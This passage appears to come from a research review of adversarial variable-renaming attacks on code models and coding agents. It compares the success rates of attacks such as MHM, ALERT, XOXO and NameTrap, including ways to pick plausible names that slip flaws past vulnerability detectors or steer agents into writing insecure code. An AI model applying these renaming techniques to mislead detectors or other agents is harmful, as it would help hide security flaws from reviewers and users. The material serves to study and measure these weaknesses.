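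Participants strongly preferred DIRTY's names, but did not answer significantly more questions correctly with them. Yang, Grandel and colleagues also measured how similar the suggested names were to the originals, using edit distance, VarCLR and other metrics, and found no correlation between these scores and gains in comprehension. The study used only four functions, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship.

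One function visits every node of a tree and calls another function on each. DIRTY named the wrong parameter `cmp`, short for "compare", and gave it a matching function type. It named the parameter that actually held the function `e`. Almost everyone who saw the generic version correctly matched the parameters to their purposes, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got it wrong. Some of them said they had relied on the names, which one called "very intuitive". Participants who answered correctly had looked at which parameter the code called.

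## How success rates change when names must be plausible

An attack success rate usually counts every renaming that makes a model fail, including those a programmer would find absurd. To measure how much a naturalness constraint lowers this rate, an experimenter would attack the same model on the same programs, with the same search and equally long lists of names, and change only the kind of name listed. The published comparisons all depart from this design in some way, and their estimates of the reduction differ.

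### Random names against similar and context-aware ones

Du and colleagues tested five attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, each fine-tuned for clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarization. Four of the attacks rename identifiers. The fifth changes only the code around them, for instance by adding dead code, and had an average success rate of 12.1%. The table gives averages for the four renaming attacks over all nine combinations of model and task. A query is one request for the victim model's output.

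| Attack | How it chooses new names | Average success rate | Average queries per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | At random | 57.8% | 1,614 |
| WIR | At random | 38.8% | 213 |
| ACCENT | Nearest names by cosine | 36.4% | 160 |
| ALERT | CodeBERT's predictions for the context | 20.3% | 1,946 |

On these averages, MHM succeeds almost three times as often as ALERT, but the two attacks differ in more than the kind of names they use. MHM draws up to 30 new names in each of up to 100 rounds, so it may try thousands of names on one program, while ALERT has only 30 candidate names for each variable. ALERT makes more queries than MHM, but its genetic algorithm uses many of them to test new combinations of the same names.

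Comparing WIR with ACCENT is fairer. Both have 30 candidates per identifier, replace one identifier at a time, never return to one they have replaced, and need similar numbers of queries. WIR's random names lead by only 2.4 points, and the result depends on the task. Against CodeBERT, WIR had a higher success rate on summarization (79.8% to 64.9%), but ACCENT had a higher one on vulnerability detection (31.1% to 18.2%). ACCENT also did better on vulnerability detection against the other two models.

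ACCENT beat MHM on clone detection and vulnerability detection when the victim model was PLBART, so keeping new names close to the old ones does not always weaken an attack. But ACCENT sets no minimum similarity, so some of the names in its successful attacks may also look odd.

A better search can recover some of the success lost to a constraint. Like ALERT, BeamAttack gets its candidate names from CodeBERT, but it starts with the kinds of statement that matter most for the task and follows several promising versions of the code at once. On clone detection, it fooled CodeBERT on 22.4% of inputs, compared with 14.5% for ALERT. BeamAttack also updates its lists of candidates as the code changes, so the two attacks do not use exactly the same names. BeamAttack did better in all of Du and colleagues' tests, but when Mu later ran both attacks, ALERT did slightly better on vulnerability detection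 against two of the three models.

Limiting the number of new names also lowers success rates. Du and colleagues let MHM rename at most three identifiers, all from one part of the program. With this limit, its best success rate against CodeBERT was 26.1% on clone detection, down from 47.1% without the limit, and 21.1% on vulnerability detection, down from 57.1%.

This limit did little to protect summarization. Attacks succeeded 88.8% of the time when they could rename up to three identifiers, chosen from the method's own name and its parameters, and 61.3% of the time when they could rename only one. Some of the summaries counted as model failures are probably reasonable descriptions of the code under its new name.

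### ALERT and MHM with the same names

Yang and colleagues report that ALERT had an average success rate of 39.1% on CodeBERT, compared with 25.0% for MHM. On GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also learns how data moves through a program, the rates were 48.8% and 30.2%. MHM had to choose from ALERT's natural candidates in this test, so the difference comes from ALERT's search and isn't evidence that natural names work better than random ones.

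Yang and colleagues asked people to rate the names from unrestricted MHM, but they did not report how often it succeeded. Their study therefore cannot show how much an attacker's success rate drops when the names must be natural.

Comparing two studies gives a rough idea of how much natural names lower an attack's success rate. On clone detection against CodeBERT, MHM succeeded on 20.1% of inputs with ALERT's names in Yang and colleagues' test, and on 47.1% with random names in the later test by Du and colleagues. Both teams used the same filtered dataset and gave MHM the same number of rounds. Some other setting must have differed, because ALERT's own success rate fell from 27.8% in the first study to 14.5% in the second. If the second test was harder for every attack, natural names lower MHM's success rate by more than the gap between 20.1% and 47.1% suggests.

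The averages from the ALERT study also partly reflect small or easy tests. The authorship results are consistent with a sample of only 109 programs, with ALERT fooling CodeBERT on 39 of them and MHM fooling it on 21. In vulnerability detection on FFmpeg and QEMU code, CodeBERT was only 63.8% accurate, and ALERT fooled it on 53.6% of the functions it had classified correctly.

ALERT did far worse against a more accurate victim model. Du and colleagues tested vulnerability detection on Java code from the OWASP Benchmark, a suite of test cases for security tools. Their CodeBERT victim was 98.7% accurate, and ALERT's success rate against it was 4.2%, compared with 57.1% for MHM. Mu used the same benchmark and found success rates of 1.7% for ALERT and 41.9% for MHM.

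A mild new name may be enough to change a model's answer when its confidence is low, but not when it is high. If so, a naturalness constraint reduces an attacker's success most against the more accurate models, which are also the ones a project would want to use. The two datasets also differ in language and origin, so accuracy may not fully explain the results.

### One search with three kinds of names

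*Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It combines seven search methods with three sources of names. The first source produces random strings of characters. The second is ALERT's method, with 30 names per variable. The third also starts from CodeBERT's suggestions, but keeps the 90 names that least change the embedding of the whole program.

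For a C parameter `pic`, which refers to a video frame, these sources supplied `IXSfZ`, `pc` and `pics`. The attacks targeted CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. The models were tested on three familiar tasks and on identifying which of 250 programming problems a Java program solves. In one example of this last task, changing `count` to `nil` was enough to make a model choose the wrong problem.

The table shows success rates for a greedy search, averaged over the three models. For the last row, three developers with more than five years of experience judged a sample of altered programs from the authorship task. Wen and colleagues converted the developers' scores into a detection rate, where 100% means a developer found all the code unnatural.

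| | Random strings | ALERT's method | Whole-program similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 50.6% | 52.1% | 62.8% |
| Clone detection | 3.7% | 15.2% | 11.8% |
| Identifying the problem | 59.0% | 52.2% | 63.2% |
| Vulnerability detection | 69.4% | 61.2% | 66.1% |
| Average success | 45.7% | 45.1% | 51.0% |
| Developers' detection rate | 97–100% | 6–10% | 21–35% |

With greedy search, attacks succeed almost as often on average with ALERT's names as with random strings. ALERT's names lowered the success rate by 7 to 8 points on two of the tasks, but random strings did so badly on clone detection that the averages are nearly equal. The overall drop was clearly larger with two of the other six searches. MHM's search succeeded 45.6% of the time with random strings and 38.0% with ALERT's names, and a genetic algorithm 53.2% and 49.3%. With three others, the success rates for the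 two kinds of names were within about a point of each other. The last search, which limits how far the code may move from the original, succeeded 46.0% of the time with ALERT's names and 23.6% with random strings. Even the 7.6-point drop with MHM's search is far smaller than the 37-point gap between MHM and ALERT in the study by Du and colleagues.

The lists of random strings were probably shorter than the lists of ALERT's names, so the comparison may understate how much requiring plausible names lowers success rates. A failed attack has to try its whole list, yet on clone detection, where greedy attacks with random strings almost always failed, they still made only about a quarter as many queries as those with ALERT's names. Longer lists would have given the random strings more chances to succeed.

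Differences in list length also complicate the comparison between the two natural sources. With greedy search, whole-program similarity had a success rate about 6 points higher than ALERT's method, but it had three times as many candidate names per variable. Its constraint is also weaker, since one new name barely changes the embedding of a whole program. The developers judged its names unnatural roughly three times as often as ALERT's.

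The results on FFmpeg and QEMU code fit the idea that accurate models are harder to fool with natural names. The three victim models were only 62% to 64% accurate on this data, and ALERT's natural names fooled them nearly as often as random strings did. On the OWASP code, where the models were almost always right, the gap between random and natural names was many times larger.

### Whether odd names work because they are odd

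Du and colleagues suggest that MHM succeeds so often because its names take a program out of distribution, making it unlike the code the model learned from. Neural networks often do worse on unfamiliar input. If this explains the result, requiring ordinary names removes the cause of many failures, and attacks with natural names will always be weaker.

The results on clone detection do not fit this explanation well. A random string like `IXSfZ` is at least as unfamiliar as `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, which comes from a real program. Yet MHM's search succeeded on only 3.7% of inputs when it used random strings in the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, compared with 44% to 47% when it used real names in the tests by Du and colleagues. Both teams used pairs of Java methods from the same collection. CodeBERT was the only model attacked in both studies, and the random strings may have come from shorter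 lists, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

Real names may work better because the model associates them with particular kinds of code. If `qmp_async_cmd_handler` appeared often in one kind of code during training, the model may treat it as evidence of that kind, whereas it has probably learned little about `IXSfZ`. If this explanation is right, an attacker could mislead the model just as well with an ordinary name from the wrong context as with an absurd one, provided the search can find such a name.

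On the other tasks, random strings fooled the models more than half the time. Either the strings' unfamiliarity or the loss of the original name may be enough to cause these failures. If a model identifies a programming problem mainly by a variable called `count`, any replacement without the same association could make it fail. An experimenter could separate these causes by comparing replacements from equally long lists of neutral names such as `v1`, random strings, and common names from unrelated programs.

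### Counting only the successes that look natural

Mu published both the success rates of several attacks and GPT-4's naturalness scores for the successful examples. Mu did not combine the two, but multiplying them gives the share of inputs on which an attack both fooled the model and produced code that GPT-4 scored 3 or higher out of 5. For ALERT on clone detection,

```
11.07% × 7.96% = 0.88%
```

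so fewer than one input in 100 yielded an example that passed. The next table gives the same calculation for three attacks on CodeBERT.

| Task | Attack | Success rate | Successes scoring 3 or more | Inputs with a passing success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | MHM | 36.59% | 0.42% | 0.15% |
| | ALERT | 11.07% | 7.96% | 0.88% |
| | BeamAttack | 17.52% | 14.12% | 2.47% |
| Vulnerability detection | MHM | 41.94% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
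| | ALERT | 1.67% | 4.05% | 0.07% |
| | BeamAttack | 1.62% | 14.06% | 0.23% |
| Summarization | MHM | 90.55% | 1.36% | 1.2% |
| | ALERT | 39.43% | 23.91% | 9.4% |
| | BeamAttack | 44.69% | 42.69% | 19.1% |

Checking whether names are plausible reverses the ranking of MHM and ALERT. MHM fools the model on clone detection more than three times as often as ALERT, but ALERT produces an example that passes the check almost six times as often as MHM. Published success rates are therefore a poor guide for an attacker who needs plausible code.

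Summarization remains by far the easiest task to attack. In vulnerability detection, where an attacker has the clearest reason to hide odd names from a reviewer, hardly any attacks succeed with plausible names. BeamAttack's 0.23% success rate there corresponds to about nine functions. Its rate against PLBART was higher but still low, at 2.9%.

How low these figures should be depends on who judges naturalness. GPT-4 rated ALERT's code as much less natural than the programmers in the original ALERT study did. If those programmers are right, most of ALERT's successes would pass as natural, and its 11.07% success rate on clone detection would fall only a little. The reversal between ALERT and MHM is more dependable, because both people and GPT-4 rated MHM's names far lower than ALERT's.

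### Why a check afterwards finds too few

This calculation would understate what an attacker could achieve even if GPT-4's scores were perfect. An attack stops once the model fails, so it usually finds only one of the successful versions of each program.

Suppose 20 renamings of a function would fool a detector, and two of them look natural. An attack that stops at a random one of the 20 has a 10% chance of landing on a natural one. In the other 90% of cases, a naturalness check after the attack rejects the renaming, and the function counts as safe. A search that accepted only natural names would skip the 18 unnatural renamings and continue until it found one of the two natural ones or ran out of queries.

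An attacker can also run an ordinary attack several times and keep the best result. If each successful version of a program had an independent 7.96% chance of passing, as the average for ALERT on clone detection suggests, the chance that at least one of ten versions would pass is

```
1 − (1 − 0.0796)^10 ≈ 0.56
```

This would raise the share of inputs with a passing success from 0.88% to about 6.2%. The true gain would be smaller because versions of one program resemble each other. A function that is vulnerable only to a strange name will keep producing strange versions. Still, 0.88% is closer to a lower limit than to an estimate of what a determined attacker could do.

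The same reasoning applies to MHM. Its vocabulary comes from real programs and so includes many ordinary names, but its search does not favor them. MHM's near-zero results after the check are therefore weak evidence of how well a similar search would do if it could use only ordinary names.

### A larger drop for English text

Researchers who attack language models with English text have measured the effect of a constraint more directly. Morris and colleagues' raters often found that such attacks changed a sentence's meaning. The team used people's judgments to set how similar a replacement word and the edited sentence had to be to the originals. With these stricter limits and a grammar check, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

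No comparison of renaming attacks shows a drop that large, but none of them set its limits this way. ALERT keeps the 30 best-ranked names even if a programmer would accept only five of them, and ACCENT does the same. Their success rates therefore still include attacks that use many names people would reject. Allowing only names that programmers had approved might reduce success much further.

Code also gives an attacker more choices than English does. A word in a film review may have only a few replacements that preserve its meaning and fit the sentence, whereas programmers suggest dozens of names for the same variable. An attacker can also rename several variables at once without introducing syntax errors or changing what the program does. The drop for English text is therefore a reason to be wary of success rates measured under loose constraints, but it doesn't predict how much the rates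 would drop for code.

### Newer classifiers

Strike, the 2026 attack that ranks borrowed names by FastText similarity, succeeds more often than ALERT, but its results do not show how much the similarity ranking lowers its success rate. Duan and colleagues tested a version that only renames identifiers, without the structural changes that Strike normally makes first. Averaged over three tasks, it succeeded 63.0% of the time against CodeBERT, 53.2% against CodeGPT and 48.4% against CodeT5. ALERT's average over the same models and tasks was about 43%. To measure the ranking's effect, Duan and colleagues would have needed a third version that could use any name from the same programs.

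Weak victim models probably raise these averages. The vulnerability detectors were only 64% to 65% accurate, and the full version of Strike made them misclassify 98.5% of the functions they had classified correctly. Duan and colleagues describe the data as the Juliet test suite, but the number of functions and CodeBERT's accuracy exactly match those that Yang and colleagues reported for FFmpeg and QEMU. One of the descriptions or tables may therefore be wrong, which makes this result hard to compare with others.

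Most of the models attacked in these experiments are small and date from 2020 and 2021. Duan and colleagues also attacked two somewhat newer ones, StarCoderBase with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion. They used Strike and CODA, which both change structure as well as names. Strike fooled Qwen on 99.96% of the functions it had classified correctly, and CODA on 96.18%. But Qwen was only about 62% accurate before the attacks, and the test did not separate the effect of names from that of other changes.

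### Names chosen without access to the victim

The success rates so far apply to attackers who can query the victim repeatedly, often more than a thousand times per program. An attacker trying to get a flaw past a company's private detector may not be able to query it. They could instead prepare the names on another model and hope that the names transfer, meaning that they also fool the detector.

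Wen and colleagues tested whether examples that fool one model also fool another, using examples made from their two natural sources of names. Of the examples that fooled one model, 24% to 33% also fooled a second, depending on the attack. The success rate was only 12% to 15% when measured against all the programs that the second model had classified correctly. Losing access to the victim model can therefore matter more than having to use natural names for an attacker who gets one attempt.

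In their transfer attack on code search, Wang and colleagues chose names using CodeT5+, a small embedding model, and tested the altered programs on larger models. The attack increased the programs' similarity to the query, and a naming-style rule that preserves underscores and capital letters barely reduced this gain on CodeT5+. The rule also had little effect on Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times larger, where the gain fell from 0.400 to 0.393.

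The effect on search results depends heavily on how many altered programs target each query. When Wang and colleagues altered 10% of the irrelevant programs to match each query, the commercial model Voyage-code-3 ranked the correct program first only 4.4% of the time, down from 79.4%. They also tried a setting that was harder for the attack, with 20 queries, a shared collection of 500 programs, and only one altered program per query. With the two larger models tested there, the correct program stayed in the top five as often as before, but it often lost first place.

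### Large language models choosing between functions

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are far larger and newer than the models usually attacked. Given a detailed description and a set of functions in one of five programming languages, each model had to pick the matching function. The researchers replaced two of the wrong functions with altered versions, again using names chosen on CodeT5+. The table gives the average accuracy over the five languages.

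| Names in the two altered functions | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Attack without the style rule | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Attack without the preference for words like those in the query | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| Full attack, with both | 77.0% | 78.0% |

The attack lowered accuracy by roughly 4 points without the style rule and by 17 to 18 points with it, and both models did worse with the rule in every language. Du and colleagues found the opposite for smaller models, where attacks with random names succeeded most often. Wang and colleagues think incoherent names are less likely to mislead large language models.

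That explanation is plausible for this task, where a name helps the attack by making the wrong function look like a match. A long string of unrelated word fragments does this badly, while `load_fast` suggests a function that loads data quickly. Removing the preference for words similar to those in the query also weakened the attack, so the names' meaning mattered as well as their form.

The test does not show that natural names generally work better against large models. Wang and colleagues did not ask people to rate the names, and their style rule allows invented words such as `dataest`. Names also have more influence when a model chooses a function to match a description than when it decides whether a function has a security flaw. To run a comparable test on vulnerability detection, researchers would give a large model the same functions with equally long lists of random and plausible names,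 and count how often each list contained a name that changed a correct answer.

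## Misleading names in tests of language models and coding agents

A misleading name takes away a true clue and adds a false one. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to give a model the same program with original, meaningless, and misleading names. Shen and colleagues did this with a test they call Face/Off.

### One program under four sets of names

Face/Off compares each original program with three renamed versions. The mild version uses names that CodeBERT represents as similar to the originals. The anonymous version uses placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`. The misleading version takes its names from a randomly chosen, unrelated function. Unlike an attacker, Shen and colleagues did not search for the most harmful names, so their scores describe typical renamings rather than the worst ones.

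The tests covered four tasks. In matching, a model decides whether a description fits a function. In search, it ranks programs against a description, scoring 100 if the right program always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. In summarization, the score is ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's words and their order match a reference summary. In completion, the model continues a function from its first line and the start of its body, without the usual description, and its code has to pass tests. The table averages the scores over the models that did each task.

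| Task | Models | Original | Mild | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (accuracy) | 4 | 87.8% | 83.6% | 80.0% | 67.2% |
| Search (rank score) | 3 | 92.8 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 43.4 |
| Summarization (ROUGE-L) | 8 | 19.8 | 15.5 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| Completion (tests passed) | 4 | 75.9% | 68.3% | 74.2% | 56.8% |

Misleading names produced the lowest score for every model on every task. In matching, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-3.5-turbo reached only 57.2%. In most of the matching errors, the models rejected a correct description.

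It is less certain whether mild or anonymous names do more harm. For GPT-3.5-turbo, one table lists a matching accuracy of 71.46% with mild names, and another lists the same figure with anonymous names. In completion, anonymous names did less harm than mild names for all four models. Shen and colleagues suspect that a similar name can create a wrong association, while an anonymous name such as `var0` does not.

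The summarization scores are weak evidence that a model understands the code. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the code's tokens, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries still scored 15.0, about the same as for unshuffled code with anonymous names. A summary can evidently get most of its score by mentioning the right topic.

The models are also old for a 2026 study. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 all date from 2024 or earlier, and CodeBERT, one of the four smaller models, dates from 2020.

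### Do the answers follow the false names?

Shen and colleagues also asked the four larger models to choose between the correct description and a description of the function the borrowed names came from.

| Model | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

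The three stronger models lost almost no accuracy with placeholder names, so the code alone was enough to identify the right description. With misleading names, they chose the false description 21% to 27% of the time, which loss of information alone does not easily explain.

Misleading names shifted the summaries in the same direction. The summaries resembled the description of the function the names came from more than that of a random third function, but they were still closest to the correct description.

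In one code completion task, the function computes the mean absolute deviation of a list of numbers. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly with the original names and with placeholders. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted even and odd numbers, although the line already in the body computed an average. The right answer is debatable here, as it was for summaries, because a programmer would also have to guess whether the name or the average was the mistake. This objection applies less to tasks that involve choosing a description for a finished function.

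The effect also depends on which name is changed. When Shen and colleagues replaced a single identifier, the average summary score was lowest for function names (16.8), compared with 18.5 for parameters and 19.0 for local variables, even though a function's name occurs only about once in its code. ALERT and similar attacks that do not change function names may therefore miss the most influential identifier.

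As a control, Shen and colleagues chose 317 variables whose type, such as text or a list, follows from the code around them. They asked three models for each variable's type under its original name, a placeholder and a name that suggested another type, leaving the rest of the code unchanged. Average accuracy was 87.8% with the original name, 86.0% with the placeholder and 87.1% with the misleading name. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini did better with misleading names than with placeholders.

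Shen and colleagues conclude that names matter less when nearby code determines the answer. That is reasonable, but the control left all the other names accurate, while the main tests changed every eligible local name at once, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

### Attempts to make models ignore names

Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy on summarization. For the larger models, they either added examples of renamed code with correct answers or told the model that names might be false and to replace them with placeholders first. Several scores with misleading names rose, but none matched the scores with the original names.

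Training CodeT5, one of the smaller models, only on anonymous code raised its score with misleading names from 11.7 to 15.0 but lowered its score with original names from 22.6 to 20.9. Training it on an equal mix of original and anonymous code avoided that loss but raised the score with misleading names only to 12.3.

An ordinary program could replace names with placeholders more reliably than a language model could. On the task of choosing between two descriptions, this would have restored almost all of the three stronger models' accuracy. But it would also remove good names from code without misleading ones, and summaries of code with placeholder names scored about a quarter lower than summaries of the original code.

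### Predicting what a program prints

A model can often guess a function's purpose from its name, but it has to follow the code to predict the exact output for a given input. In that task, misleading names do not always lower accuracy the most.

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues compared four kinds of name replacement on GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The programs came from the benchmarks ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models.

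| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholders | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Strings of similar-looking characters | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Misleading names hurt performance the most in only one of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Names made of near-identical characters did the most harm, perhaps because a model tracing the code can mistake one variable for another. A misleading name that is distinctive avoids this confusion. ClassEval included only 37 programs, so small differences there mean little.

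Part of the performance drop from any renaming occurs because the new names disrupt a model's recall of the benchmark. When Le, Pham and colleagues changed the inputs of LiveCodeBench programs, Llama 4 Maverick gave the answer to the old input nine times with the original names and three times with misleading names.

In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave 20 short Python and JavaScript functions to models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared the models' results with those of 50 computer science students who had done the same tasks in an earlier study. The table leaves out five models that scored below 25% even with the original names.

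| | Original | Meaningless | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

Both models' accuracy fell by about ten points or more with misleading names and by almost nothing with meaningless ones. Most of the loss was in JavaScript. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 58% to 38% in JavaScript and from 70% to 65% in Python. There were ten functions per language, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the gap.

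The students as a group did about equally well with both kinds of name. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take the rise among the most experienced students as a sign that these students rely on structure more than on names. But the rise could easily be chance, since 55.6% matches 15 correct answers out of 27 and 44.0% matches 11 out of 25. These results don't contradict the experiment in which misleading names led professional developers to wrong conclusions about library methods, because those developers had to explain what a method does, not calculate one output.

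Newer models can still lose accuracy on this kind of task. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 23 points after renaming, a much larger drop than was typical of the models in that study. The smaller GPT-5 Nano fell only from 97.2% to 93.9%, so a more capable model is not always more robust.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and obfuscated code

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested whether wrong names survive when a model turns deliberately obscured JavaScript back into readable code. The tests used two programs, one that arranges a graph by simulating physical forces and one that finds a path on a grid. Before obscuring the programs, Guzmán Lorenzo replaced some names with wrong ones, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes points apart. There were 192 automated runs under 50 conditions, 183 with Claude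 Opus 4.6 and nine with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the basic test, wrong names appeared in the restored code in all eight runs on the first program and all five on the second. A run counted even if the correct name also appeared somewhere in the code. Asking the model to check each name against the mathematics, or warning it that names might be adversarial, did not help. The name `attraction` remained in all 12 runs used to compare such prompts.

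The model often seemed to identify what the code did. In 15 of 17 runs on the first program, it used a wrong name in the code but described the operation correctly in a comment or in its explanation. Guzmán Lorenzo scored these cases alone and knew which names were wrong.

When the prompt asked for a fresh implementation instead of a restoration, `attraction` appeared in one of five runs, and the path-finding program had no wrong names in five runs. This suggests that the model treated restoration as something like translation, in which it should keep the original's words. That reading is defensible, because the decoded names are the best available evidence of what the original contained. However, a wrong name could mislead the next reader, who may trust it and skip the comment.

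The plausibility of the names made little difference. In all five runs, the model kept `combustion` as the name of the repelling force and `invoice` as the name of a distance estimate. In another test, where all the replacements were engineering terms, the model corrected them every time. It may detect a consistent vocabulary from the wrong field more easily than a set of unrelated words.

In a few exploratory runs on readable code, the model corrected the wrong names by checking the calculations. The problem therefore seems to depend on the task and the obfuscation. Tests on two programs, mostly with one model, cannot show how common it is.

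### Names that influence new code

A coding assistant reads existing files to write code that fits them, so a name in one file can affect the code it writes elsewhere. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) renamed identifiers in code that a model received as context, without changing what that code did, and checked whether the model's solution to a separate Python task became faulty.

The attack produced a bug in an average of 83.7% of the tasks that each of eight models had solved correctly. On a separate security benchmark, it produced working code with a security flaw in 52.3% of cases. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose security figures are based on very few tasks. Claude's 40% is consistent with four successful attacks out of ten, and GPT-4.1's 50% with six out of 12.

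As with the older attacks, an attack succeeds if it finds one harmful renaming, and Claude needed an average of 145 queries per task on one of the bug benchmarks. The results therefore don't show that an ordinary renaming is likely to cause a failure.

Štorek and colleagues also tested GitHub Copilot. After they shortened a variable's name by one word, Copilot wrote a search feature open to SQL injection, in which text typed by a user can run as a database command. They reported the problem and say it appears to have been fixed. A reviewer would have had little reason to object to the shorter name, but the researchers did not have people judge the names. They measured naturalness by counting changes and by CodeBLEU, which did not correlate with programmers' ratings in Mu's comparison.

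### NameTrap

*NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which read files, edit them and run commands with little supervision. The researchers removed some lines from Python files taken from public GitHub projects and had the agents complete the files. One version of each file had identifiers chosen to suggest an insecure completion, and other versions had random or neutral names. The table shows how often the completed file contained the intended type of security weakness.

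| Agent | Chosen names | Random names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 30.8% | 17.7% | 13.1% |
| Claude Code | 25.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Codex | 24.7% | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| mini-swe-agent | 26.7% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| Aider | 56.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| OpenHands | 23.4% | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| Average | 31.1% | 11.8% | 6.6% |

The rate for the original files was 0%. All six agents ran the same model, a compressed version of Qwen-3.5-27B, so the rows for Claude Code and Codex do not describe the Anthropic and OpenAI models people normally use with them.

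The 0% makes the original files look safer than they were, because Chang and colleagues kept only files that had produced no such weakness in ten completions. A file that produces one in 5% of completions still has a 60% chance of passing that screening. The original files might therefore have had a rate above 0% in new runs, which could account for some of the 6.6% for neutral names. The gap between chosen and random names is more informative, but selection may affect it too. A file with chosen names entered the test only if it had already produced the weakness in a trial, and Chang and colleagues do not mention such a requirement for the other two versions.

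The samples are also small. Aider's 56% is consistent with ten files and ten completions per file, and the figures for OpenHands are consistent with eight files. Still, chosen names had the highest overall rate for all six agents, and leaving out Aider lowers the average only to 26.1%.

Chang and colleagues also ran three of the agents with ten models. The average success rate was 22.3%, but it depended heavily on the pairing of agent and model. Gemma-4-31B produced the weakness in 75.0% of completions with OpenCode and 11.8% with Codex. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both smaller models in their families, had rates of 5% to 12% and 8.8% to 40%, respectively. None of the studies described here tested misleading names on the most capable models available in late 2026.

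Adding a sentence that told the agent to avoid security weaknesses lowered the average only from 22.3% to 19.2%, and the rate rose in 15 of the 30 pairings. The renamed files did not yet contain the intended weaknesses, so seven analysis tools found none of them there. Chang and colleagues counted a success only when one of two free scanners, Bandit or Semgrep, reported the weakness in the finished code. A project that ran both scanners on everything its agents wrote would therefore have received a warning in every case counted. But a warning does not prove that anyone could exploit the code, so some of the successes may be harmless.

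When Chang and colleagues ran XOXO on their own files, it succeeded only 2.1% of the time. They allowed it 200 queries, whereas it had needed about 3,000 to 6,000 per task on the security benchmark in the original XOXO study. They also counted only one intended type of weakness per file. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how XOXO would do with more attempts.

No person rated the names in NameTrap either. The researchers checked that only identifiers had changed, but this does not show that a developer would find the resulting code normal. An attacker would not need to deceive a developer who lets an agent use the file without reading it first. Chang and colleagues published none of their files, and Štorek and colleagues tested Copilot in a simulated environment, so neither study shows how often anyone attempts such attacks outside research.

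### Why random names did best against older classifiers

In tests by Du and colleagues, MHM's random names misled small classifiers almost three times as often as ALERT's context-aware ones. In NameTrap, by contrast, names with a chosen meaning succeeded almost three times as often as random names. One explanation is that the older models failed on unfamiliar input, while newer ones process the meaning of names well enough to be misled by it.

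Face/Off does not support such a clean division, because CodeBERT also did worst with misleading names. Its search score was 93.1 with the original names, 72.8 with placeholders and 37.1 with misleading names. The scores of GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 followed the same order on their tasks. Unfamiliar names can still harm large models, as the strings of similar-looking characters did.

The older comparisons were instead between ALERT's names, which are close in meaning to the originals, and MHM's unrestricted names from real programs. ALERT's rule excludes many misleading names, so MHM's advantage does not show that nonsense names are more effective attacks than misleading ones.

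How much a misleading name harms a model's performance seems to depend more on the task than on the model's age. The harm is greatest when names normally reveal the answer, as when the model has to say what a function is for or finish an incomplete file. It is smaller or less consistent when the model has to work out a type or an output. Detecting security flaws falls in between, because a name like `user_input` is a useful clue but not conclusive.

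A naturalness constraint that keeps new names close to accurate old ones rules out many of the misleading names that worked in Face/Off, although opposites such as `minText` and `maxText` can still satisfy it. A constraint that requires only ordinary-looking names would allow most of those misleading names.
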